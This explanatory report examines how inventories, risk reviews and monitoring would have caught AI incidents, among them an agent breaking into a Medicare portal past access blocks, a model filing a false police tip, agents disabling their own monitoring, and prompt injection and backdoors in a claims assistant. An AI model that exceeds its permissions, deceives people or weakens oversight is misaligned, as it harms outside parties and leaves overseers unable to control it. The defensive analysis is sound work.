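Logs of prompts and tool calls would have been little use, because the theft took place outside the model. Software that monitors laptops and servers might have flagged a Python program that read many stored keys and then contacted an unfamiliar address. The alert would probably have come too late to stop the theft, which might take only seconds. After the alert, the insurer could still have prevented further damage by using its inventory to find and cancel the stolen keys.

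The damage could have been worse if the insurer had used LiteLLM as its gateway. The attackers could then have stolen the keys to many AI services at once, and investigators could not have fully trusted the gateway's logs.

### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government portal for data on health spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

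OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into Services Australia's Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time.

OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had found a way to run instructions on the server without a password. It had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information. The agent reached four Australian government systems in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

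| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI recorded it internally | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| From the internal record to the email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email until staff read it | 10 to 11 September | 36 hours |
| From reading the email to confirming the flaw | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |

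The confirmation came 88 days after the breach, and OpenAI told no one at the agency for the first 83. OpenAI has said that it wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, but that it should have shared its early findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologises for both the access and its response.

OpenAI had much more information about the incident than Services Australia did. It knew what task it had given the agent and could reconstruct what the agent had done. It found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, so the evidence had been in its records since June. The delay suggests no alert prompted anyone at OpenAI to act at the time.

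An operator using the combined workflow would have listed this agent in its inventory. The most important fields would have been its live internet access and its missing safeguards. A risk review should have rated that combination high-risk, even though the agent's task was only to research health spending. The operator could then have given the agent a copy of the public data or limited it to a list of approved websites.

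The operator could also have monitored for a run of refused requests, which is a useful warning sign, like a run of failed tool calls. According to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page, the agent reportedly got past repeated access blocks. If software had paused it after the third refusal, it might never have tried the Medicare portal.

Services Australia could have seen unusual requests to its website and a new file on its server. It had no access to the agent's task or reasoning and might not have been able to tell that the requests came from an AI system, so the incident would have looked like an ordinary break-in.

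An AI inventory would have been little help to Services Australia, because the agent belonged to someone else and could attack the portal whether or not the portal contained any AI. An ordinary inventory of public websites and regular security testing would have been more useful. The agency's testers helped confirm the flaw within five days of OpenAI's email, but this is only weak evidence that they would have found it unaided, because OpenAI had told them where to look.

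An ordinary fixed rule could have flagged the new file, since a server that publishes statistics should rarely create files at the request of an anonymous visitor. Information Age's timeline lists no action by Services Australia between the breach and OpenAI's email. The agency may have had no such alert, or nobody may have followed it up. Because the breach happened around dawn, an alert would have been most useful if software had blocked the connection automatically or a night-shift analyst had been ready to act.

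The agency also lost time because of how it received outside reports. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The cybersecurity team started assessing the email on Friday afternoon and began testing the flaw on Monday. Bot Mutiny reports that Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, although OpenAI had offered a briefing in its first email.

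The insurer could avoid much of this delay at little cost by publishing an address for security reports, setting it to alert whoever is on duty, and deciding in advance who will call the sender.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model wrote that it might have information about the case and had seen someone "matching the description" near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page contained no description of the killer.

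The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, labelled as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. The police called the 81-day delay "unacceptable". Some news reports give the delay as two months.

The false tip was one of several incidents reported in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In other cases, Claude exploited basic software flaws to run commands on a server, or got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

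The operator could easily have listed this test in an inventory. A risk review could also have found the weakness by comparing the task with the model's instructions. Anthropic had forbidden purchases, logins, new accounts, destructive submissions and the entry of personal details, but had not told the model to avoid submitting forms.

A reviewer who asked which actions the model could take would have learned that it could submit forms to strangers' websites. The reviewer could then reasonably have asked what would happen if one of those websites belonged to the police or a hospital. Anthropic could have allowed a short list of actions and blocked everything else, instead of listing forbidden actions, or it could have run the test on copies of web pages.

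The operator could also have stopped the tip with a simple rule that blocked every form submission to a live website. Software can often recognise a form submission without judging whether the content is true. Anthropic would have lost some test results, but the police would have received nothing. An alert alone would probably have been too late, because the model could finish the form in seconds.

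Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It plans to keep access off until it confirms that its monitoring will reliably catch such behaviour.

Anthropic could show that the tip was false by comparing the model's instructions, the web page and the invented text. The police had only a message from a stranger, which is what a tip form is supposed to collect. Listing the website in an inventory would not have revealed who would use it. A review might have raised the general problem of false tips, but the police could hardly have solved it by refusing tips from strangers.

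The website labelled the tip as spam, which kept investigators from wasting time on it but also made discovery less likely, because nobody had a reason to look at it. If the model had written a more convincing tip, a detective might have pursued it without learning that the witness did not exist.

### Searching an operator's records afterwards

In both cases, the operator had the best evidence but took weeks or months to use it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how difficult searching such evidence can be. It covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests.

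Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. The scan left out another group of tests that also had internet access, and one of them contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic discovered these tests in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

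It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. Reading the selected transcripts at five minutes each would have taken people about 767,000 hours, so an operator of this size has to rely on software for most of the work.

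A configuration mistake caused all four incidents. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were connected to the internet. An inventory entry based on the intended design would also have wrongly recorded that the tests had no internet access. Checking only whether an asset is in the inventory therefore gives the inventory too much credit when the entry is wrong.

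The insurer runs far fewer agents than Anthropic or OpenAI, so it could check its records much more easily. Each week, it could compare the connections listed in the inventory with the addresses its agents contacted. If the entry for a coding agent listed no outside websites but the network log contained 40, somebody should find out why.

For this check, the insurer should log connections from its agents' tools to other websites as well as traffic through its gateway for AI models, because the tools may bypass the gateway. If one of its coding agents broke into another company's website, the insurer could then find the relevant records and warn that company promptly.

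### The five cases compared

The answers in the table are judgements about what a competent version of the workflow would have caught, not findings by investigators. The last two incidents have two rows each because the operator and the affected organisation had different information.

| Incident | Would the asset have been in an inventory? | Would a risk review have flagged the weakness? | Would monitoring have raised an alert in time? |
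|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Yes, as an approved product | Probably the general danger, but not the specific flaw | Unlikely |
| Salesloft Drift | Yes, but perhaps without its token | Yes for excessive access, no for the theft from the supplier | Possibly, if software cut off bulk exports |
| LiteLLM | Only with a complete list of libraries, including indirect ones | Yes for the general danger of bad updates | Probably too late to stop the theft, but perhaps in time to cancel keys |
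| Medicare portal: OpenAI | Yes | Yes, because the agent had internet access and few safeguards | Possibly, if repeated refusals paused the agent |
| Medicare portal: Services Australia | The portal, in an ordinary inventory, but not the agent | Possibly, through ordinary security testing | Possibly, through a rule about new files |
| Philadelphia tip: Anthropic | Yes | Yes, because the instructions allowed form submissions | Yes, if the rule also blocked the submission |
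| Philadelphia tip: police | The website, in an ordinary inventory, but not the agent | Only the general problem of false tips | No, although the spam label kept the tip from investigators |

Well-known incidents are not a representative sample of what goes wrong when companies use AI, because the public hears about an incident only if someone notices and discloses it. The sample leaves out attacks that nobody detected, which would make any workflow look worse, and most attacks that companies stopped early, which would make it look better.

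The mix of cases is also unusual. Two of the five involve AI developers testing their own models, which the insurer does not do on nearly the same scale. None involves an employee pasting a claimant's medical report into a public chatbot, which is probably much more common. The table can help a company find gaps in its own practices, but the number of favourable answers is not a meaningful estimate of how many incidents the workflow would catch.

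## Which threats does the combined workflow miss, and why?

A company could have carried out all three practices well and still lost data to EchoLeak. Some threats get through because a tool is weak or badly set up, and a better tool would catch more of them. Others get through because the evidence does not exist or the company cannot access it. Against those, the insurer needs safeguards that work even if nobody notices the attack.

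| Blind spot | What fails | What helps without detection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that no discovery source reaches | The inventory, and the other two practices with it | Contracts that keep new AI features off until the insurer agrees | Useful features arrive later |
| A hosted model that its supplier changes | The inventory and the risk process | Dated versions and notice of changes | Improvements arrive later |
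| Harmful work within an agent's permissions | Monitoring | A person who checks payments against the original documents | Staff time |
| Poisoned data and hidden behaviour | All three, until something triggers the behaviour | Isolation from tools and data | A less flexible assistant |
| Chains of permitted steps | The risk process and monitoring | Permissions that shrink at each hand-off | Some legitimate tasks fail |
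| Harm that is complete before anyone reads the alert | Monitoring | A delay before risky actions take effect | Claimants wait longer |

### AI that no discovery source reaches

Suppose the insurer bought its video-meeting software before it had any AI features, and the vendor now switches on automatic call summaries in an update. Claims handlers discuss injuries on these calls, so a model starts processing medical details. The insurer gets no new invoice and staff sign in at the same web address, so the inventory has no entry for the feature and nobody reviews the risk. The vendor also holds the logs.

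The estimate of unseen assets would also fail to reveal the problem, because an asset that cannot appear in either source does not affect the overlap between them.

A company can also fail to monitor part of a system it knows well. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on the contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026.

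Better tools could narrow the gap if vendors published machine-readable lists of their AI features and updated them with each release. They could not close it, because an employee can photograph a medical report with a personal phone and send the picture to a chatbot without leaving anything for the insurer to find.

A contract can help without any discovery if it requires the vendor to keep new AI features off until the insurer agrees to them. But the insurer would wait longer for useful features, and a large vendor may refuse to change its terms for a customer with 2,000 staff.

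### A hosted model that its supplier changes

If the supplier replaces the model behind "Example Large" without notice, the inventory entry becomes wrong and the risk rating is still based on a test of the old model. Monitoring can detect the change only if the assistant's behavior changes noticeably.

A more capable model is not always safer in a customer's set-up. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same two programming tasks to five Anthropic models, working alone and in teams. Switching from one agent to a team reduced safety most with the most capable model on one task, and least with that model on the other. The study compared models known to be different, not silent updates, but the result suggests that customers cannot predict how a model change will affect safety from the model's general ability.

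Repeating the October test helps, but 50 hidden instructions are too few to detect a change reliably. Suppose the assistant follows 8% of such instructions on average, and an update doubles this to 16%. If the insurer treats eight or more failures out of 50 as a sign of change, about 4% of tests on an unchanged model will give a false alarm, and 44% of tests after the update will miss the doubling. With 500 instructions and a threshold of 51 failures, the false alarm rate would be about the same, but the test would almost never miss the doubling.

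Better testing can therefore close much of this gap, at least for attacks the insurer knows about. Staying on one dated version of the model also helps, but the insurer would go without improvements, including any better resistance to prompt injection, until it had tested the next version.

### Harmful work within an agent's permissions

Suppose the engineers have restricted the database account's permissions so that the assistant can only add notes to the current claim. A policyholder sends a $3,000 repair invoice containing a hidden instruction to write that the photographs confirm the damage. The assistant writes the note, and a handler who trusts the note approves the payment. Neither a fixed rule nor a comparison with usual behaviour would flag anything, because the assistant used the right tool on the right claim with an approved key.

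Here the inventory and risk register are correct, but monitoring fails because the note is false in a way that only the photographs can prove, not the logs. Tallam describes a similar limit of the proposed control system, which restricts what an agent may do but not what someone can get the model to write. Software that judges whether an action fits its purpose has trouble even with easier cases, some of which Claude Code's automatic reviewer missed.

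A second model could compare each note with the photographs and would probably catch crude lies. But it would have to read the attacker's documents, which would expose it to hidden instructions too. A reviewing model that never reads the documents avoids this danger but cannot detect a false note. Better models may ease this trade-off. If the photographs are also fake, though, the insurer may have no evidence of the fraud.

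The insurer can have a handler look at the original documents before approving any payment above $2,000. At four minutes per check, 30 such claims a day would take two hours. An attacker who learns the limit could ask for $1,900 instead, so the insurer should also check a random tenth of the smaller claims. Someone who sent five false claims of $1,900 would still have a 59% chance of getting them all past the random check. Random checks limit how much a persistent fraudster can take, but they do not prevent the first few losses.

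### Poisoned data and hidden behaviour

None of the three practices would reveal a backdoor in the insurer's rented model before someone used it. The bill of materials lists the training data as "unknown", the October test does not include the trigger phrase, and monitoring has nothing unusual to record. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that a large training set does not offer much protection either.

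The insurer could not find the trigger by trying phrases at random. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 2.5 billion two-word phrases, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take 29 days. Testing every three-word phrase at the same speed would take almost 4,000 years.

Hidden behaviour can also arise without an attacker if a model is misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developer's intentions. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. It argues that the expected harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low, but acknowledges that some forms may be "harder to find and more harmful than we expect". It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make good test results weaker evidence of good behaviour in real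 use.

A developer with the model file can study the model's inner workings, and its tools for doing so may improve. The insurer rents the model and can only send it text and read the replies, so its inability to inspect those inner workings is close to a limit of the method.

Isolation reduces the damage instead. The insurer could split the assistant into a reader that opens emails but has no tools, and a second part that has tools but never receives the emails. The reader would pass on only fixed fields, such as the claim number, date and amount. A trigger phrase or hidden instruction cannot fit into a field that accepts only a number. Tallam describes a related design called CaMeL, which works out the steps of a task from the trusted request alone, so untrusted text cannot change them.

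The split assistant would be less useful, because a person would have to read any letter that did not fit the fields. The part that reads letters could still pass on a wrong amount. A trigger that reached the second part directly, such as a certain date, would still work, so that part would need narrow permissions too.

### Chains of agents in which each step is allowed

Suppose the insurer replaces the claims assistant with several agents. A planner reads emails and selects actions, and a writer updates the database. Each agent has its own inventory entry and an acceptable risk rating. But if the planner sends the writer a request to change a bank account, ordinary access control typically checks only the most recent caller, which is the writer. The writer has permission to change any field, so the request goes through.

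Tallam proposes checking the whole chain. If *C*₁ is the set of actions the first agent may take, *C*₂ the set for the next, and so on, the last agent may take only the actions that appear in every set:

*C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ∩ … ∩ *C*ₙ

| Agent | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Planner | Read emails, search documents, add notes |
| Writer | Add notes, change any field |
| Writer, when acting for the planner | Add notes |

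The proposed system also tracks what happened earlier in a session. After an agent reads a confidential file, the system could block that agent from sending data outside the company for the rest of the session, even though each action is normally allowed.

Better tools could therefore close much of this gap. When Tallam tested the part that makes these decisions, the limits held in every trial and each decision took less than ten microseconds. Tallam has not yet tested the full system with live agents. The insurer would also have to define every agent's permissions carefully, and a legitimate task would fail whenever one agent in the chain lacked a permission the task needed.

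### Teams of agents that check less

Restricting agents' permissions does not help when each agent does its own job and none checks the result. Srinivasan and colleagues studied this problem by asking agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

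No program could achieve both safety and savings, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so even a program that treated 27 of the sepsis patients and discharged everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

Either a single agent or a team wrote the program. In a team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, which could not message each other. The researchers typically ran each arrangement about 30 times with each model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. On the other task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos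 Preview and between 12 and 17 for the other four models.

To find out why, the researchers had a model read the transcripts and note whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams tended to stay within their own part of the work, even when they saw harm they would have fixed if working alone. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. Single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams, but only 4 points more once the analysis accounted for testing, noticing and fixing. The researchers did not vary these behaviours directly, so the result does not prove that they caused the gap, and the link was weaker for the news recommender.

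One attempted remedy, having agents review each other's work, did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy had two parts. One coding agent became the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. The manager also wrote a safety specification for all the agents before dividing up the work.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team |
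|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points, which could be due to chance |
| Safety specification | 15.2 points |
| Single agent | 24.1 points |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 points |

The lead seems to have worked by getting agents to test and fix the program. The specification had little effect on testing and probably made the agents more cautious in general. Teams using Opus 4.1 showed a similar pattern when they wrote consulting proposals, some of them for unethical projects. An independent ethics lead raised the teams' ethics scores above those of a single agent.

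The study covered only Claude models, and none of the agents was under attack. It still shows a weakness in the workflow, because every agent could have a correct inventory entry and a log with no sign of trouble while the team produced something dangerous. The insurer should assess and test the team as a single system.

Copying the remedy exactly would create a new risk, because a safety lead that can change anything is a valuable target for prompt injection. Such broad access also goes against the advice to keep permissions narrow. The insurer could instead let the lead read everything and stop any step, but Srinivasan and colleagues did not test that version.

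### Harm that is complete before anyone reads the alert

An agent can send a medical report to a stranger in under a second, before any analyst can read an alert. Detection can also take much longer. Anthropic took about seven months to identify the January 2026 incident, which its first scan of transcripts had missed.

Better detectors can shorten the delay. Blocking can remove it for attacks that software recognises, though it causes some false alarms. But if a person has to decide, some delay is unavoidable.

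The insurer can instead delay the payment. Suppose it takes 15 hours on average to detect and respond to an attack, as in the Trellix survey, and that response times follow an exponential distribution, in which most cases are faster than average and a few are much slower. If the insurer held payments to any changed bank account for 24 hours, it would respond in time in 80% of cases. A 48-hour hold would raise this to 96%. Claimants who really had changed banks would wait a day or two longer for their money.

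A hold on payments does not prevent leaks, and nobody can take back a medical report once a stranger has read it. To guard against leaks, the insurer has to limit what the assistant can read, so handlers would sometimes have to look up older documents themselves.

### Weak spots in the monitoring itself

A company's monitoring may also cover less than outsiders believe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version,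 they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal report and did not test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says Anthropic redacted nothing and the review's conclusions did not change. The finding deserves weight because it rests on Anthropic's own examples. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* also lists an instance of "unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources" among the topics in Anthropic's report.

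The insurer has even less information about its model supplier than METR had about Anthropic, so it should set the claims assistant's permissions as if the supplier's monitoring would catch nothing.

Agents can also interfere with monitoring. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. A company should therefore keep monitoring settings where its agents cannot change them.

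### The reply from supporters

Supporters of the combined workflow can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that it is worth having if it limits the damage from undetected attacks and speeds up the response to the rest. Tallam cites an old principle from the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder that a system which cannot prevent a break-in should at least record it reliably. For example, Anthropic had kept the transcripts from its January incident, so it could still identify the incident months later and notify those affected.

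By the insurer's estimates, narrower permissions would cut the expected annual loss from $400,000 to $100,000 even if monitoring missed every leak. Narrowing permissions is an old safeguard, and applying it to the claims assistant requires neither an AI inventory nor a detector. However, the insurer still needs the inventory to work out which of its other AI assets need the same fix.

The benefit of a faster response depends on how quickly the harm builds up. If a thief uses a stolen key to copy 1,000 records a day, cancelling the key after 5 days instead of 60 protects 55,000 records. If the thief copies everything in the first half hour, cancelling the key earlier protects none of them, although the insurer can still warn claimants sooner. A faster response helps least with AI that the insurer has never found, because the insurer cannot narrow that AI's permissions and may have no logs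 to search.

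## Is there evidence that the combined workflow reduces breaches or their cost?

No published study appears to have tested whether companies that link an inventory, a cyber risk process and real-time monitoring have fewer or cheaper breaches. The GAO audits checked the quality of inventories, and the detector tests counted how many attacks were caught, but neither measured harm. The nearest evidence comes from surveys, especially IBM's annual study of data breach costs.

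### What IBM found

For the 2026 edition of IBM's report, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations that had a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The researchers held 3,558 interviews across 17 industries, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), a detailed account of the report. IBM (2026), which sponsored and analysed the research, puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million.

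| Finding | 2025 study | 2026 study | Share of which organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a security incident involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% | All in the study |
| Had an incident involving an AI model or application | 13% | 21% | All in the study |
| Lacked proper access controls for AI | 97% | 92% | Those with an incident involving a model or application |
| Had no finished AI governance policy | 63% | 68% | All in the study |
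| Regularly audited for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% | Unclear |
| Governance and security teams worked together | Not asked | 19% | Unclear |

In the 2026 study, 43% is about 259 organisations and 21% is about 126. The 92% therefore describes roughly 116 organisations, not 554.

The last two rows are unclear because IBM (2025) gave the 34% as a share of organisations that already had a finished policy, while ComplexDiscovery reports the 29% as if it covered the whole sample. Only 32% had a finished policy in 2026. If the audit question went only to those organisations, about 9% of the whole sample audited for unapproved AI.

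The rise from 63% to 68% also came entirely from the share still writing a policy, which rose from 22% to 33%, while the share with no policy at all fell from 41% to 35%.

Ponemon asked about six governance controls in both years, and five were less common in the 2026 sample. Strict approval before deployment fell from 45% to 38%, governance software and governance frameworks each fell from 39% to 33%, staff training fell from 36% to 30%, and audits also fell. Only adversarial testing, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, rose, from 22% to 25%.

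Few organisations monitored the machine identities in their AI workflows. According to the law firm Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), 46% of organisations secured these identities, and 36% of those organisations, or about 17% of the sample, monitored how the identities behaved.

### The strongest hint in the data

The figures on access controls come closest to suggesting that a safeguard works. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 40% of all the organisations used access controls on AI models and data. If this question and the one behind the 92% measured the same thing, the sample divides roughly as follows:

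| | Organisations | Had an incident involving an AI model or application | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI access controls | 241 | 10 | 4% |
| Without them | 361 | 116 | 32% |

Hindsight could explain some of the eightfold difference. Someone whose AI system has leaked data is likely to conclude that its access controls were not "proper", while someone with identical controls and no incident may see nothing wrong with them. The result also supports only restricting access, not the workflow as a whole.

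IBM's cost figures for particular attacks are based on small groups of organisations. Incidents involving prompt injection cost an average of $5.89 million, almost three times the insurer's estimate of $2 million for a leak. But the two most common causes of AI incidents, compromised connections or applications and badly configured cloud services, each accounted for 27% of cases, so prompt injection affected at most about 34 organisations, and perhaps far fewer. I would not raise the insurer's estimate based on so few cases, but IBM's figure is a reason to test a higher one in the calculation.

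### Why a study of breached organisations cannot settle the question

Every organisation in the sample had a breach, so the study cannot show whether any practice prevents breaches. That would require data on how common the practice is among similar organisations that had no breach.

Of the breached organisations in the study, 32% had a finished AI policy. This doesn't show whether having a policy was linked to a lower risk of a breach, because that depends on how many similar organisations had one. If 32% of all similar organisations had a policy, breaches were equally common with and without one. If 60% did, organisations with a policy had about a third of the risk of the others. If only 20% did, they had nearly twice the risk.

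The average cost of a breach can rise when a safeguard works. Suppose a company would have had five breaches costing $1 million each and one costing $7 million, for a total of $12 million and an average of $2 million. If the workflow prevents four of the $1 million breaches, the company's total losses fall to $8 million, but its average cost per breach rises to $4 million.

The study has other weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledge. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) says that Ponemon did not choose organisations at random, so nobody can calculate a margin of error, and that the sample probably leans towards organisations with mature security programmes. Interviewees reported on their own organisations and marked costs on a number line, and the researchers extrapolated some costs, such as the value of lost customers. They also excluded very small and very large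 breaches from the average. According to ComplexDiscovery, the 2026 edition has similar limits.

Ponemon recruits different organisations each year, so the figures do not show that any company dropped its controls. Some of the changes could also be due to chance, even in a random sample. If only organisations with a policy answered the audit question, the fall from 34% to 29% compares about 222 organisations with about 193, and a gap of that size would often appear by chance. The rise in shadow AI incidents is much too large to be chance, but it could reflect a different mix of organisations or better detection.

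IBM also has a commercial interest in the findings. The web page for the study, *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), places advice on securing AI agents beside links to IBM products that do so. This interest may influence which figures IBM emphasises and how it describes them, but it does not make the figures wrong.

### Cause and correlation

IBM says that AI and automation in security work save an average of $1.93 million per breach. Breaches cost an average of $4 million at organisations that used these tools extensively, compared with $5.93 million at those that used none. But ComplexDiscovery points out that the study did not adjust for how good each organisation's security was in other ways.

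Suppose researchers study 200 companies that had a breach. Half have mature security, with experienced staff, tested backups and a practised response plan, and their breaches cost $4 million each. The other half have none of this, and their breaches cost $6 million each. The combined workflow makes no difference to the cost in either group, but the companies with mature security are more likely to have adopted it.

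| | Companies with the workflow | Companies without it | Cost of each breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature security | 80 | 20 | $4 million |
| Less mature security | 20 | 80 | $6 million |
| Average cost | $4.4 million | $5.6 million | |

Breaches cost $1.2 million less on average at companies with the workflow, although the workflow did not save any company money. The gap would disappear if researchers compared mature companies only with other mature companies. In practice, researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured, and a security team's experience is hard to measure.

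The same problem affects the finding that breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $5.39 million, about $400,000 more than the overall average. Large companies have more staff who might use unapproved chatbots, and their breaches probably cost more. Location could also matter. US breaches cost an average of $11.5 million, so a few extra American companies in the shadow AI group would raise its average whatever tools their staff used.

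IBM's study also includes a rough measure of what an inventory might be worth. Organisations with poor visibility of their applications had breaches that cost $201,165 more than average, or about 4% of the average cost. The study examined each cost factor separately, so a company cannot add the figures together to predict its savings. Poor visibility may also be a sign of a disorganised company whose breaches would have cost more anyway.

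### Other surveys and claims data

Surveys that include companies without a breach avoid IBM's most serious limitation. The UK technology department's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT, 2026) covers a random sample of 2,112 businesses, of which 43% had identified a breach or attack in the previous year. The median cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and even among medium and large businesses, 95% of cases cost no more than £10,000.

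These costs are far below IBM's because DSIT includes phishing emails that did no damage, and because most British businesses are tiny. IBM includes only data breaches, and its average covers those that exposed thousands of records. The insurer would need to adjust either figure before using it as the expected cost of a leak.

The DSIT survey asks about ordinary versions of all three practices:

| | All businesses | Large businesses |
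|---|---|---|
| Has a list of critical assets | 29% | 70% |
| Carried out a cyber risk assessment | 30% | 72% |
| Uses security monitoring tools or monitors users | 48% | 91% |
| Identified a breach or attack | 43% | 69% |

The association in the table between security practices and breaches does not mean that the practices cause breaches. Large businesses probably attract more attacks, and DSIT notes that small ones may have less sophisticated monitoring and so miss more of them. Good monitoring increases the number of incidents a company knows about, which is a serious problem for any study of the combined workflow. For example, a company that starts looking for shadow AI will almost certainly report more of it the following year.

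The survey contains little about AI. Of the businesses that were using, adopting or considering it, 24% had security practices for managing its risks. Comparing this figure with the 32% of IBM's sample that had a finished AI policy is not a reliable way to judge whether policies help, because the questions differ and IBM's sample probably contains much larger organisations.

A better way to study cause and effect is to follow the same organisations over time. DSIT's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) does this for medium and large businesses and high-income charities. It finds that organisations harmed by an incident were more likely to have improved their basic security controls by their next interview, while those whose incidents did no harm showed no clear change.

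Breaches can therefore lead companies to add controls, as well as being affected by them. If the insurer bought a detector after the December attack, a survey the next month would record a company with both a detector and a recent breach. Researchers need to know whether the control or the breach came first.

DSIT also reports that 44% of organisations willing to continue after the survey's third round of interviews did not take part in the fourth. If organisations that had suffered an embarrassing breach were more likely to leave, the remaining sample would make organisations look safer than they are. The survey tracks general security practices, so it cannot yet show whether the combined workflow for AI reduces breaches or their cost.

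Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers many more cases, with over 22,000 confirmed breaches from almost a hundred contributors. It is good evidence of how attackers get in. Among financial and insurance companies, 22% of breaches began with a software vulnerability, 20% with phishing and 15% with misused credentials. But because the report too starts from incidents, it cannot show how often companies with a particular safeguard avoid a breach.

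Verizon's figures do suggest a limit to what the workflow could achieve. Many breaches begin in ways that have little to do with the victim's own AI. For example, an AI inventory would not stop a criminal who tricks an employee over the phone. Even a very effective workflow might therefore only slightly reduce a company's total number of breaches, so researchers should count incidents involving the company's AI separately.

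Insurers' claims data could fill some of the gaps. A cyber insurer knows which customers made no claim, how much it paid those that did, and often what security measures each customer described when applying. It could compare later claims from customers with and without an AI inventory.

Claims data has its own biases. It leaves out losses below the excess (the part the customer pays) and losses the policy does not cover, and applicants have a reason to exaggerate their security. It also includes only companies that buy insurance. In the DSIT survey, 10% of businesses had a specific cyber policy, though others had some cover within a broader policy. Verizon's contributors include insurance brokers and reinsurers, but its report does not compare claims from companies with and without the three practices. I know of no published claims study that makes this comparison.

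### A study that could answer the question

The most direct test would be to introduce the workflow at randomly chosen companies and count their real breaches, but this would need a very large sample. Suppose companies like the insurer average 0.2 leaks a year and the workflow halves this to 0.1. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to follow about 235 companies with the workflow and 235 without it for a year.

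Planted attacks would give an answer sooner. Several insurers could pool 18 business units that each run their own agents, and researchers could randomize when each unit gets the workflow.

| Units | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (6 units) | Usual security | Workflow | Workflow | Workflow |
| Group B (6 units) | Usual security | Usual security | Workflow | Workflow |
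| Group C (6 units) | Usual security | Usual security | Usual security | Workflow |

Every unit eventually gets the workflow, which makes it easier to persuade managers to take part. The staggered start also separates the workflow's effect from the effects of other changes. If a supplier released a safer model in month 5, all three groups would benefit, but only group A would have the workflow by then.

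The researchers would plant harmless tests at random times, including nights and weekends, without telling the security teams. Any records the tests could reach would be fake.

| Planted test | What the researchers would measure |
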